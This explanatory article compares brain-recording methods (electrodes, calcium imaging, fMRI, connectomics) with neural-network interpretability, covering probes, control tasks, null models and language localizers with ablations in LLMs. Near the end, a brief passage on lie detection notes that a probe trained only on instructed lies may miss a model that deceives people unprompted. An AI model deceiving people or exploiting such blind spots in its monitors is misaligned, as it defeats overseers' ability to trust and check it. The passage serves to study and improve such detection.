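# How brain recording and neural-network interpretability inform each other

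## How brains and neural networks are recorded

Much of neuroscience consists of recording the activity of brain cells while an animal or a person looks, moves or decides, and then working out how that activity produces the behaviour. Interpretability, a younger field within artificial intelligence research, explains what a trained neural network computes by examining its internals. Both fields have to explain behaviour that a very large number of simple units produce together and that no single unit accounts for. They have exchanged methods and theories, and researchers in one field have sometimes found patterns already known in the other. The significance of such a match depends partly on how each field gets its data, and the data are very unequal.

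### Artificial networks and transformers

An artificial neural network is a calculation that repeats one small operation many times. A unit, or artificial neuron, takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. In an example from *Neuron Interpretation*, a page of Bau Lab course notes, a unit receives activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 through weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and the products add up to about 0.67. The function, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit's activation is 0.67. A neighbouring unit receives the same three numbers through negative weights, so its total is about −3 and its activation is zero.

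Engineers arrange units in layers, each of which takes its input from the layer before. In a network that classifies photographs, the first layer receives pixels and the last produces a label. Training sets the weights. It starts with random weights, measures the error of the network's output with a formula called the objective function, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across a large set of examples. The weights stay fixed after training.

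Current language models use a design called the transformer, which Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"), and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward layer of units, which works on each position separately. The vector for "bat" might begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. Each block adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it, and interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At the end, the model converts the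 last vector into a probability for every possible next token. It is trained mainly to predict that token correctly.

### Ways of recording a brain

Neurons signal with spikes, voltage pulses about a millisecond long that travel down the axon, the cell's output fibre, to synapses, the contacts with other cells. The most direct way to record spikes is to place an electrode beside a neuron or seal a glass pipette onto it. Steinmetz, Koch and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes*, call electrode recording the gold standard of neuroscience because it resolves individual neurons, at high temporal resolution, wherever in the brain the electrode can go. However, a single electrode reaches only one neuron or a handful. Electrodes also pick up a slower signal, the local field potential, which sums the activity of small populations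 of cells. Meyer-Baese, Watters and Keilholz (2022), in *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*, give the spatial resolution of this signal as 200 to 400 micrometres.

A Neuropixels probe is a silicon needle that records hundreds of neurons at once. *Recording site placement on planar silicon-based probes affects signal quality* describes the commercial version, which is 10 millimetres long and 70 micrometres wide, with 960 recording sites, each 12 micrometres square. An experimenter can record from 384 sites at a time, a stretch of about 3.8 millimetres, and the probe samples the spike signal 30,000 times a second. Software must then match the spikes to individual cells. For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, twelve laboratories pooled recordings of 621,733 neurons from 139 mice performing the same decision task. That is a very large number for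 neuroscience, but a mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons, and the pooled neurons were not all recorded together in one animal. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer probe with four times as many channels as its predecessor.

Two-photon calcium imaging records neurons with a microscope instead of an electrode. Experimenters make neurons produce a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the cell fires, and scan the tissue with a laser. The lateral resolution is finer than a micrometre, so individual cells are easy to tell apart. The timing is less precise because the laser scans one spot at a time and calcium rises and falls slowly. According to *FACED 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo*, a few images a second are enough for calcium, but detecting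 single spikes from voltage takes hundreds or thousands. The microscope in that work recorded calcium from more than 14,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex at once, but voltage from only about 200.

These methods involve opening the skull, so researchers can use them in people only rarely, usually when a patient needs surgery anyway. The main method for human studies is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. In humans, the blood response peaks five to six seconds after the activity and is about three seconds wide, as Meyer-Baese and colleagues report. fMRI measures activity in voxels, small cubes of tissue that are typically 3 to 4 millimetres on a side in ordinary scanners and about half a millimetre in the strongest ones. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* gives a density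 of about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, at which a 3-millimetre voxel holds over 400,000. Knudsen, Lazarova and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the gap with invasive imaging*, scanned people at 10.5 tesla with voxels of 0.35 millimetres, each containing fewer than about 2,000 neurons, and could make out activity in a single layer of the visual cortex.

Even a small fMRI voxel averages over many neurons, which can hide how differently they behave. *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity* describes recordings from an electrode array in 1.5 cubic millimetres of macaque cortex, made while the animals lay in a scanner. As the local fMRI signal rose, some neurons became more active and others, mixed in among them, became less active. Researchers can still learn a good deal from the pattern across many voxels, but they can't treat each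 voxel as one large neuron. Applying similar averaging to a neural network can show how much it matters. For *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*, researchers treated AlexNet, an image-recognition network, as if it were a brain and blurred neighbouring units together to simulate what fMRI would have shown.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage at the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields just outside it. Both track activity to within about a millisecond, which is finer than fMRI, but they locate it less precisely. *First activity and interactions in thalamus and cortex* notes that neither can detect a single neuron, so the signal comes from a huge number of cells acting together. The skull weakens and blurs the voltages, so EEG has a spatial resolution of 10 to 20 millimetres. Magnetic fields pass through bone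 with little distortion, so MEG locates activity more precisely than EEG.

None of these methods shows how the cells are connected. To map the connections, neuroscientists slice fixed tissue thinly and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Francis Crick wrote in 1979 that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS project has since come close to providing both for one mouse. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) first used calcium imaging to record about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched films. They then cut the same tissue, a block of 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 millimetres, into nearly 28,000 slices. Five microscopes ran for six months and produced 2 petabytes of images at a resolution of about 4 nanometres. Software traced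 more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses.

The map is static except for what the calcium recordings add, and much of it is provisional. A manual check found that the software had missed about one synapse in nine. Axons are the least reliable part, because they are thin and the software often loses track of them. Correcting one axon takes between 100 and 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon extensions a week. Bae and colleagues report checked axons for 1,433 of the some 84,000 neurons that the software and proofreaders have separated from one another.

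### What each field can read and change

Researchers studying an artificial network already have the kind of access to activity and connections that MICrONS is trying to get. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, describes the advantages. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of images, without noise, and return the next day to the same units, unchanged. They can also read the weights directly, delete a unit, fix its activation at a chosen value or change a single connection. Different researchers can study identical copies of a network, so if one reports that unit 447 in a certain layer of InceptionV1, an image network, detects cars, others can check that claim on the same unit.

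Image networks also have fewer distinct units to study than brains do, because they often reuse one set of weights at every position in the picture, making thousands of units copies of each other. Olah estimated that early vision in InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct units, compared with some 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex.

Neuroscientists can do some of this in animals. With optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, they can silence cells or force them to fire. But they cannot set one synapse to an exact value, or rerun a moment of an animal's life with everything else held constant, and when the animal dies its neurons are gone. Olah also remarked that a wiring map would not tell neuroscientists whether a connection excites or inhibits. That is now only partly true, because Bae and colleagues can use the shapes of cells in the MICrONS data to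 sort them into excitatory and inhibitory types. The strength of each connection must still be inferred from anatomy.

But this kind of access does not guarantee understanding. Neuroscientists have had the complete wiring of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* for decades, and *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) cites it as a case where the map alone did not explain the behaviour. Similarly, anyone who holds a language model's weights (for many commercial models, only the developer) can read all of the billions of numbers and still not know how the model arrives at an answer.

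### Correlates, mechanisms and Marr's levels

If a unit becomes active whenever a network is given an image of a dog, the recording shows only that the unit's activation correlates with dogs. The unit might be responding to fur, an ear, or something in the background that often appears with dogs. Silencing the unit is a better test. If the network then fails to recognise dogs, the unit plays some causal part in recognising them, but this doesn't explain how the network does it.

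In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that many interpretability studies stop once they have found a part that matters. By the definition they take from philosophy of science, a mechanism consists of parts, what each part does, and how the parts are organised in space and time to produce the behaviour. Finding a part gives only the first of these. They cite work on how language models recall facts, in which experiments traced factual information to certain middle layers, but changing those layers did not reliably change the fact as the location suggested. Neuroscience had a similar problem with speech. Researchers had long known which brain regions speech depends on, but they understood what each region contributed only after someone had proposed the steps of the computation. The speech example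 is an interpretation of history, not an experiment, but the factual-recall result is hard to dismiss and is a good reason not to treat a location as an explanation.

Vilas et al. and He et al. recommend the same remedy, a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr. Marr held that explaining any information-processing system requires describing its goal (the computational level), the procedure and representations it uses to reach that goal (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (the implementation level). He et al. illustrate the scheme with a supermarket cash register, whose goal is addition. The register could add in decimal, starting with the last digit and carrying, or in binary, and it could do either with gears or silicon.

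The levels are useful for comparing brains with networks because agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the next. Two cash registers that always print the same total may use different procedures. Engineers write a network's objective function, whereas neuroscientists have to infer the goal of a brain area. Knowing the objective is only a limited advantage, because researchers still have to work out what a language model is doing when it completes a sum or a rhyme. "Predict the next token" is the model's goal in the sense that producing offspring is an animal's goal, a comparison much like one He and colleagues use. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether research should begin with the goal. György Buzsáki prefers to document what neurons do and then ask what function they could serve, so that everyday words such as "memory" do not determine the answer in advance.

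### Borrowing, reinvention and convergence

Similarities between the two fields can arise in different ways, and each requires different evidence. The simplest is documented borrowing. For example, representation engineering drew inspiration from the Hopfieldian view in neuroscience, which focuses on explaining the activity of whole populations of neurons rather than single neurons. Representation engineering finds and edits concepts as patterns across a whole layer of a language model. The evidence for borrowing consists of citations, dates, people who worked in both fields and the researchers' own accounts.

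Independent reinvention means that researchers arrived at an idea without knowing that others already had it or were about to publish it. Vilas and colleagues published their proposal while He and colleagues were preparing their own, according to the latter group. Both groups had borrowed Marr's levels from neuroscience, but each seems to have thought separately of applying them to interpretability. Reinvention is harder to prove than borrowing, because ideas also travel through lectures, textbooks and conversation, so a missing citation is weak evidence. Olah admits at the start of his essay that he knows hardly any neuroscience, which supports reinvention where his work resembles older work on brains, though he discusses optogenetics and wiring maps with some confidence in the same essay.

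Convergence occurs when a trained network and a brain develop the same pattern without anyone putting it there. One possible example is a type of edge-detecting unit found first in image networks and then in mice. Researchers first found it through the circuits programme, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced as a search for algorithms in the connections between units.

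Historical records cannot settle a claim of convergence, so researchers need experiments, and they first have to rule out several less interesting explanations. The designers may have built the pattern in, perhaps by copying the layout of the visual cortex. The pattern may have come from the training data, which is a particular worry with language models because people wrote the text. Or the analysis may find the pattern in almost anything. To check for this, researchers use a null model, which is a system that lacks the supposed mechanism, such as a network with random weights. They run the same analysis on it and see whether the pattern still appears. They also have to report how many patterns they looked for, because two systems with millions of units each will resemble one another somewhere by chance.

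A pattern that passes these checks is a real resemblance, but it may hold at only one of Marr's levels. The case for a shared mechanism becomes much stronger when the resemblance leads to a new prediction that proves correct, for instance that silencing the corresponding parts will cause the same specific failure in both systems. That experiment may take an afternoon in a network, but it can take years in an animal and is usually impossible in a healthy person, so there is nearly always less evidence from brains than from networks.

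## Reading information from brain scans and from network layers

Until about 2001, neuroscientists usually analysed an fMRI scan one voxel at a time. They compared a voxel's signal when a person looked at faces with its signal when the person looked at houses, and marked the voxel on a map if the difference was larger than chance would explain. Most methods also smoothed the scan first by averaging each voxel with its neighbours, which treats any fine detail in the signal as noise (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019, *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*). The maps were good at showing where the brain responded most strongly to a category, and they revealed the now well-known fusiform face area and parahippocampal place area. But they did not show whether weaker responses elsewhere also carried information.

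### From single voxels to patterns

Multi-voxel pattern analysis uses all the voxels in a region together, including those that respond weakly. *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001) established the method. Six people in a scanner looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled images. Each person completed twelve runs, each with one 24-second block of every category. The researchers split the runs into odd and even halves and averaged the response patterns for each category within each half. They counted a comparison as correct if, for example, the pattern for chairs in the even runs correlated better with the pattern for chairs in the odd runs than with the pattern for shoes in the odd runs.

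Haxby and colleagues identified the right category from the patterns in 96% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. When they left out every voxel that had responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared, accuracy fell only to 94%. Using only the small area that responded most strongly to faces, they could still identify what the person was seeing 83% of the time, although accuracy for shoes was no better than chance. To check that the patterns did not simply reflect brightness or contrast, they used data from an earlier experiment with photographs and line drawings. Patterns from one kind of picture let them identify the category shown in the other kind, again with 96% accuracy.

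Haxby later told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that the study had shown that researchers can decode patterns of fMRI activity and that the visual cortex has no patches that process only one category of object. According to Hebart and Baker (2017), decoding has replaced single-voxel analysis in many areas of research, partly because it is more sensitive. The claim about the cortex is less secure, partly because of work on an artificial network. Cowell and Cottrell trained a model of object recognition on six categories of photographs from an earlier fMRI study and ran pattern analysis on one of its layers. Their results were consistent with Haxby's study and also with a 2002 study by Spiridon and Kanwisher that contradicted it. If one system can produce both sets of results, we can't tell from either set how the cortex is organised. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial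 Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that neuroscientists should test all their common analysis tools this way, on networks they can observe completely.

### How a weighted sum finds a category

Haxby's team compared correlations, but most later studies have used a linear classifier, which multiplies each voxel's signal by a weight, adds up the results and picks a category depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold. The same calculation works on the units of an artificial network. A made-up example with two units and six pictures shows why the classifier can tell categories apart even when no single unit can.

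| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Cat 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Dog 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Dog 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Dog 3 | 7 | 8 | −1 |

No threshold on unit A or unit B alone sorts more than four of the six pictures correctly into cats and dogs. Both units mostly respond to something the two categories share, perhaps the brightness of the picture. Giving unit A a weight of 1 and unit B a weight of −1 cancels out this shared influence, and a threshold of zero on the weighted sum then sorts all six correctly.

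The weights are easy to misread. If unit B responded only to brightness, the classifier would still give it a large negative weight, because subtracting it removes the effect of brightness from unit A's response. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give a similar example with two voxels and warn that a map of a decoder's weights does not show where the information is.

### Linear probes

Researchers who study artificial networks call this kind of decoder a probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate one on each of many layers in several image networks. If *h* is the list of activations in a layer, the probe's output is

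*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *W* is a table of weights with one row per category, and *b* is a list of constants, one per category. *Wh* + *b* gives each category a score, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. In the cat and dog example, the row for cats could be (1, −1), the row for dogs (−1, 1), and both constants zero. Each cat picture would then score 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", and the probe would give "cat" a probability of *e* / (*e* + *e*⁻¹), or about 0.88. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the correct categories more probable, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at different points in the network.

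ResNet-50, one of the networks tested, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the photographs wrong. The error fell almost steadily from layer to layer and reached 31% at the last block. Each layer works only from the output of the one before it, so it can't contain any information about the photograph that the pixels lack. The error falls because the layers put that information into a format that the probe can use more easily. Similarly, the file of numbers behind a photograph of a lion contains everything that the photograph does, but nobody could quickly spot the lion in the numbers.

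It is hard to tell whether this method was borrowed. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, write that probing began in neuroscience, citing studies from 2003 onwards, and that several groups later introduced it to artificial networks. They list four papers that did so, all from 2016. However, Alain and Bengio cite no neuroscience. The closest work they mention is a 2011 study of how easily a simple classifier could use each layer of a network. Linear classifiers were already a standard tool in machine learning, and the last layer of most image networks is one, so someone who wanted to know how useful an earlier layer was could easily have thought of attaching another classifier there. Alain and Bengio, at least, seem more likely to have reinvented the method from statistics that both fields use than to have borrowed it. The documented borrowing came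 later, when Ivanova and colleagues set out to bring neuroscientists' experience of interpreting decoders to people who were already using probes.

### Information that is present but not used

Much of that experience concerns what a successful decoder does not prove. Neuroscientists call one such problem "decoding from the retina". Everything a person sees passes through the retina, so a sufficiently powerful decoder could identify a cat from retinal activity, even though the retina does not recognise cats. Restricting the decoder to a weighted sum helps, because a single neuron further along could compute something similar. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also recommend training the decoder on some cats and dogs and testing it on different ones, since otherwise it may only have learned to tell particular pictures apart. Even if a decoder meets both conditions, the brain may not use the information.

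One way to test whether decoded information guides behaviour is to check whether it predicts what people do. *Decoding the Brain*, a critique of pattern analysis, credits Williams and colleagues with one of the earliest indications that some decodable information does not guide behaviour. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, searched the visual system for decodable information that does predict behaviour. They used fMRI scans from two experiments, each with 15 people, who looked at 92 pictures in one and 118 in the other. For each voxel, they trained a classifier to tell animate things from inanimate ones using activity in the surrounding patch of brain.

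The classifier draws a boundary between the two categories, and pictures fall at different distances from it. If the brain uses a similar boundary to decide, people should be slower to categorise pictures close to it, because those are ambiguous. The researchers collected reaction times online from 50 people for each categorisation task and checked whether people were faster to categorise pictures farther from the boundary.

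In the first experiment, whether a picture was animate could be decoded at 11,745 voxels, but distance predicted reaction times for animate pictures at only 6,410. In the second, the figures were 8,824 and 2,015. The gap was much wider for faces versus bodies. Decoding worked at 10,661 voxels, but distance predicted reaction times for faces at 226. Distance did not predict reaction times for inanimate pictures at any voxel.

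The study shows that the area where information can be decoded can be far larger than the area where there is any evidence that the information guides a decision. The brain may still use the information at some of the remaining voxels, since the reaction times and the scans came from different people, and noise in either could hide a real relationship. A match with reaction times is also only a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the brain uses the information, as Grootswagers and colleagues acknowledge.

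Another weakness of probes on language models is that they can learn the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed this with ELMo, an early language model, and a task in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word kept wherever it appeared. Grammar cannot help with this task, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task selectivity.

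A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A more powerful probe, a small neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have done well on the real task largely by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. When layers were compared, the first layer of ELMo gave slightly higher accuracy than the second but lower selectivity, so its higher accuracy may only mean that individual words are easier to recognise there.

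*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. This makes the control task a poor imitation of a language task. The criticism is fair, and researchers have since adapted control tasks to suit other problems. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an internal state, taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning, will work when transplanted. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position and trained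 control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes reported for the main results did better than their control probes.

A selective probe is good evidence that a layer contains the information, but the network may not use it. Ravichander and colleagues tested this with artificial data, inserting a property at random into half of the inputs. The property was irrelevant to the network's task, but probes could still decode it, according to Ivanova and colleagues. Decoding it therefore revealed nothing about how the network did the task.

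Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced, tests more directly whether a model uses a property. A researcher trains a probe to find the part of the activations that carries the property, removes that part, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. This is ablation applied to a piece of information instead of a unit. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite the finding that a probe's accuracy is not a reliable guide to how much the model depends on a property, alongside the result from Grootswagers' team. Even a change in behaviour doesn't establish where the processing happens. If removing grammatical information from an early layer harms the model, the grammatical processing may still take place several layers later.

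### The dead salmon

Decoders can also appear to find information that isn't there. The best-known demonstration in neuroscience is Bennett, Baird and colleagues' *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009). They put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion the people were feeling. They then used an ordinary single-voxel analysis to look for voxels whose signal differed between the photographs and the rest periods.

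Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 passed the test, and several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. The threshold was p < 0.001, so a voxel with no real response had a one in 1,000 chance of passing, and the expected number of false positives across 8,064 voxels was about eight. If the voxels were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or more than 99.9%. Neighbouring voxels are not independent, partly because the researchers had smoothed the data, so false positives tend to clump. This makes 16 unsurprising and explains why ignoring groups of fewer than three adjoining voxels didn't remove them. A whole scan of a living person has about 130,000 voxels, so the same threshold would produce about 130 false positives.

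The standard remedy is to correct for multiple comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive at 5%, each of the salmon's voxels would need a p-value below 0.05 / 8,064, or about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections, and no voxels were significant under either, even when they relaxed the limit to 25%.

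Scanner software already included these corrections, but many researchers did not use them. For the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues checked fMRI papers from 2008 in five journals and found that 347 of 490, or 71%, reported corrected results. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 posters did. They also pointed out that correction does not fix other errors. If a researcher picks the voxels that correlate best with some behaviour and then reports the correlation in those same voxels, the figure will be too high, because the selection favours voxels where noise happened to strengthen the correlation. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the voxels with one half of the data and measuring the correlation in the other half, much as Haxby's team compared odd runs with even ones.

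### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an equivalent of the salmon for language models. The researchers took BERT, a transformer language model, and replaced all its weights with random numbers, so that it retained nothing from training. They gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and averaged the activations over each sentence. In every layer, they found the main directions in which the activations varied and tested whether each one correlated with the labels. Without correction, several did at p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted the labels better than chance.

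The correlations are the same kind of mistake as the salmon result, and a correction for multiple comparisons should remove them. The probe's success has a different cause. A random network scrambles its input the same way every time, so a review containing "terrible" still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. Alain and Bengio noticed a similar effect in 2016. In an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% as the image passed through random layers. In both cases, the probes were reading real information, but it did not come from the network's training.

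Other methods have also produced explanations of random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Heap and colleagues, who found apparently meaningful features when they applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. It also cites Méloux and colleagues, who searched exhaustively for circuits (small sets of connected units that seem to carry out a task) in very small networks and found many that contradicted one another, including in random networks. The circuit result is more troubling than the probe result because researchers had adopted circuits partly to get beyond correlations.

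The paper sorts such problems into four types. Estimation error is the most familiar, and includes results that change with the random seed or the choice of data, as well as missing corrections for multiple comparisons. Misspecification means that none of the explanations the researcher considers fits the network well, as when they allow only weighted sums but the network does something more complicated. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The last type is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, such as measuring whether a probe can decode a concept and then claiming that the network computes it.

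A multiple-comparison correction fixes only one part of estimation error. It can remove the chance correlations in the random BERT, but not the probe's success, which isn't due to chance. It also can't help with non-identifiability, which the paper illustrates with a tiny network. An input of 0 or 1 is copied to two units, A and B, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. One explanation is that the network works through A alone, and another is that it works through B alone. Both predict every output correctly, so more data of the same kind will never decide between them. A researcher has to intervene on the units. With an input of 0, forcing A to 1 changes the output to 1, which the explanation based on B fails to predict. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation based on A in the same way. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidate explanations.

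For probes, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with a null model instead of with guessing. Researchers make many copies of the network with random weights, run the whole analysis on each, and count how many of them score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get just under 0.05.

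Three experiments show how much a probe's result can depend on whether it is compared with guessing or with random networks. In the first, probes on the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences better than guessing at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. In the second, probes labelled parts of speech, and only the middle layers beat the random networks. The third tested whether a probe on a small language model called Pythia-160m could recover the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors that enter the model already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers kept it higher, and by the end of the network the difference was very clear. The model had therefore learned something about geography, though much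 less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

The sentiment result does not prove that BERT's layers learn nothing about sentiment. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, and a larger test might have confirmed it. A random network is also only one possible null model. Researchers can instead randomise only some layers, shuffle the labels, or use a copy of the network from partway through training, and each of these isolates something different. Randomising the layers but keeping the word vectors, as in the geography experiment, measures what the layers add. Interpretability researchers have an advantage here over neuroscientists, who cannot scan a living brain with the usual anatomy and random connections, and for whom a dead fish is a much cruder control.

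### Pope's argument from brain research

Despite these problems, the AI researcher Quintin Pope has argued that the history of brain research is a reason for optimism about interpretability. Pope asks readers to imagine that aliens have handed over a collection of AI systems, each one unique and always running. Nobody can copy them, pause them or see their training data. Investigators have only 1960s technology and may insert up to ten electrodes into each system, all much larger than its circuits. Brain researchers worked under similar constraints and learned more than most people would expect. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner found places in rats' brains where an electric current acted as a reward, and Robert Heath reported similar results in humans ten years later.

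Evolution did not select brains for being easy to understand. Pope reasons that if they turned out to be this accessible anyway, there must be many powerful designs that people can understand, and engineers who deliberately look for them should do better than evolution did. Pope suggests that brains may have an advantage because their connections are sparse, which could lead them to store each concept in fewer places. Pope concedes that the brain results may be less impressive than they look, because of publication bias and overselling.

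Critics replied that finding useful clues about a system is different from understanding it. A classifier might detect that a network is processing something about blueberries without anyone knowing how the network reasons about them. Critics also objected that the reward areas only roughly match the everyday idea of reward, and that the mismatch could be disastrous if people relied on a similar reading to control a very capable AI. Pope answered that the argument was only that much more interpretable networks are possible, not that neuroscience methods would work on current ones.

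Even in that form, the argument depends heavily on one striking success. Olds and Milner found a place where stimulation changes behaviour, which a decoder alone can't show, but their finding does little to explain how the brain calculates what is rewarding. The example was also chosen in hindsight from decades of research, so it can't show how often such attempts work. The case for building interpretable networks may still be good, but it would need evidence from networks.

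The discussion also covered lie detection, where reading a brain or a network would be especially valuable. One commenter noted that researchers can calibrate a detector for a person by having them tell a few truths and a few lies in a scanner, and wondered whether AI systems could provide the same feedback. Pope guessed that getting a model to lie reliably would be harder, but that collecting many examples would then be much easier. More examples would not remove the problem that control tasks were designed to expose. If every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction, and it may then miss a model that deceives people without being told to.

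## Locating specialised units and removing them

A probe can show that a layer contains some information, but not which units an ability depends on. To find brain areas that specialise in one ability, neuroscientists use a functional localizer. They scan a person under two conditions that differ mainly in the process of interest, such as viewing faces and viewing objects, and keep the voxels that respond more strongly in the first. Researchers have since used the same procedure on language models, where they can also delete the units they find.

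### Functional localizers in fMRI

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, scanned 15 people. In 12 of them, an area in the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, was more active when they saw faces than when they saw assorted objects. Faces might hold attention better, or the area might respond to anything alive, so the researchers located the area in each person and tested it on new pictures. It responded more strongly to intact faces than to scrambled ones, to faces than to houses, and to faces with the hair hidden than to hands. The difference between faces and hands remained when people had to match successive pictures, which made them attend to both.

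These later tests examined only one area, chosen beforehand, so the researchers avoided the problem behind the dead salmon result and did not have to correct for thousands of voxels. Kanwisher (2017), in *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, attributes the paper's influence more to this method than to its specific findings.

The position of such an area varies from person to person, so averaging a group of brains at the same coordinates mixes voxels that respond in one person with voxels that don't respond in another. Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010), in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, suspected that this was why imaging studies had found little sign of areas specialised for language, even though brain damage can impair language very selectively. Their localizer compares responses to sentences ("THE DOG CHASED THE CAT ALL DAY LONG") with responses to lists of non-words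 ("BOKER DESH HE THE DRILES LER CICE FRISTY'S"), which people can pronounce but which have no meaning.

In three experiments with 37 people, Fedorenko and colleagues compared brain responses to sentences and non-words and identified 13 candidate language regions, each present in at least 80% of participants. Sentences could have produced stronger responses because they are more interesting, so one group also had to remember whether a given item had just appeared. This task is harder with non-words and should have drawn more attention to them, but the activations looked similar with and without it. This localizer scan took 15 to 20 minutes, and *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* presents a much faster one.

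Researchers now usually search within broad zones where language areas tend to lie and keep the 10% of voxels with the highest t-values. A t-value is the difference between the average responses in the two conditions, divided by the uncertainty in that difference. This rule always selects some voxels, even in a brain with no specialised area, so the evidence for specialisation has to come from how the chosen voxels respond in new data.

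### Language units in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) took this localizer from neuroscience in *The LLM Language Network*. They gave 18 language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, more than twice as many as a person typically sees in a scanner. They recorded every unit at the output of every transformer block and ranked the units by t-value. In a model with 32 blocks and 4,096 units per block, the top 1% is about 1,300 of 131,072 units.

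They then ablated the top units in 10 models, none larger than 13 billion weights. For comparison, they ablated three random sets of the same size, drawn from the remaining units. Normally, all the models they show continue "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Mistral-7B still did so after losing a random 1% of its units, but produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" after losing its top 1% of language units.

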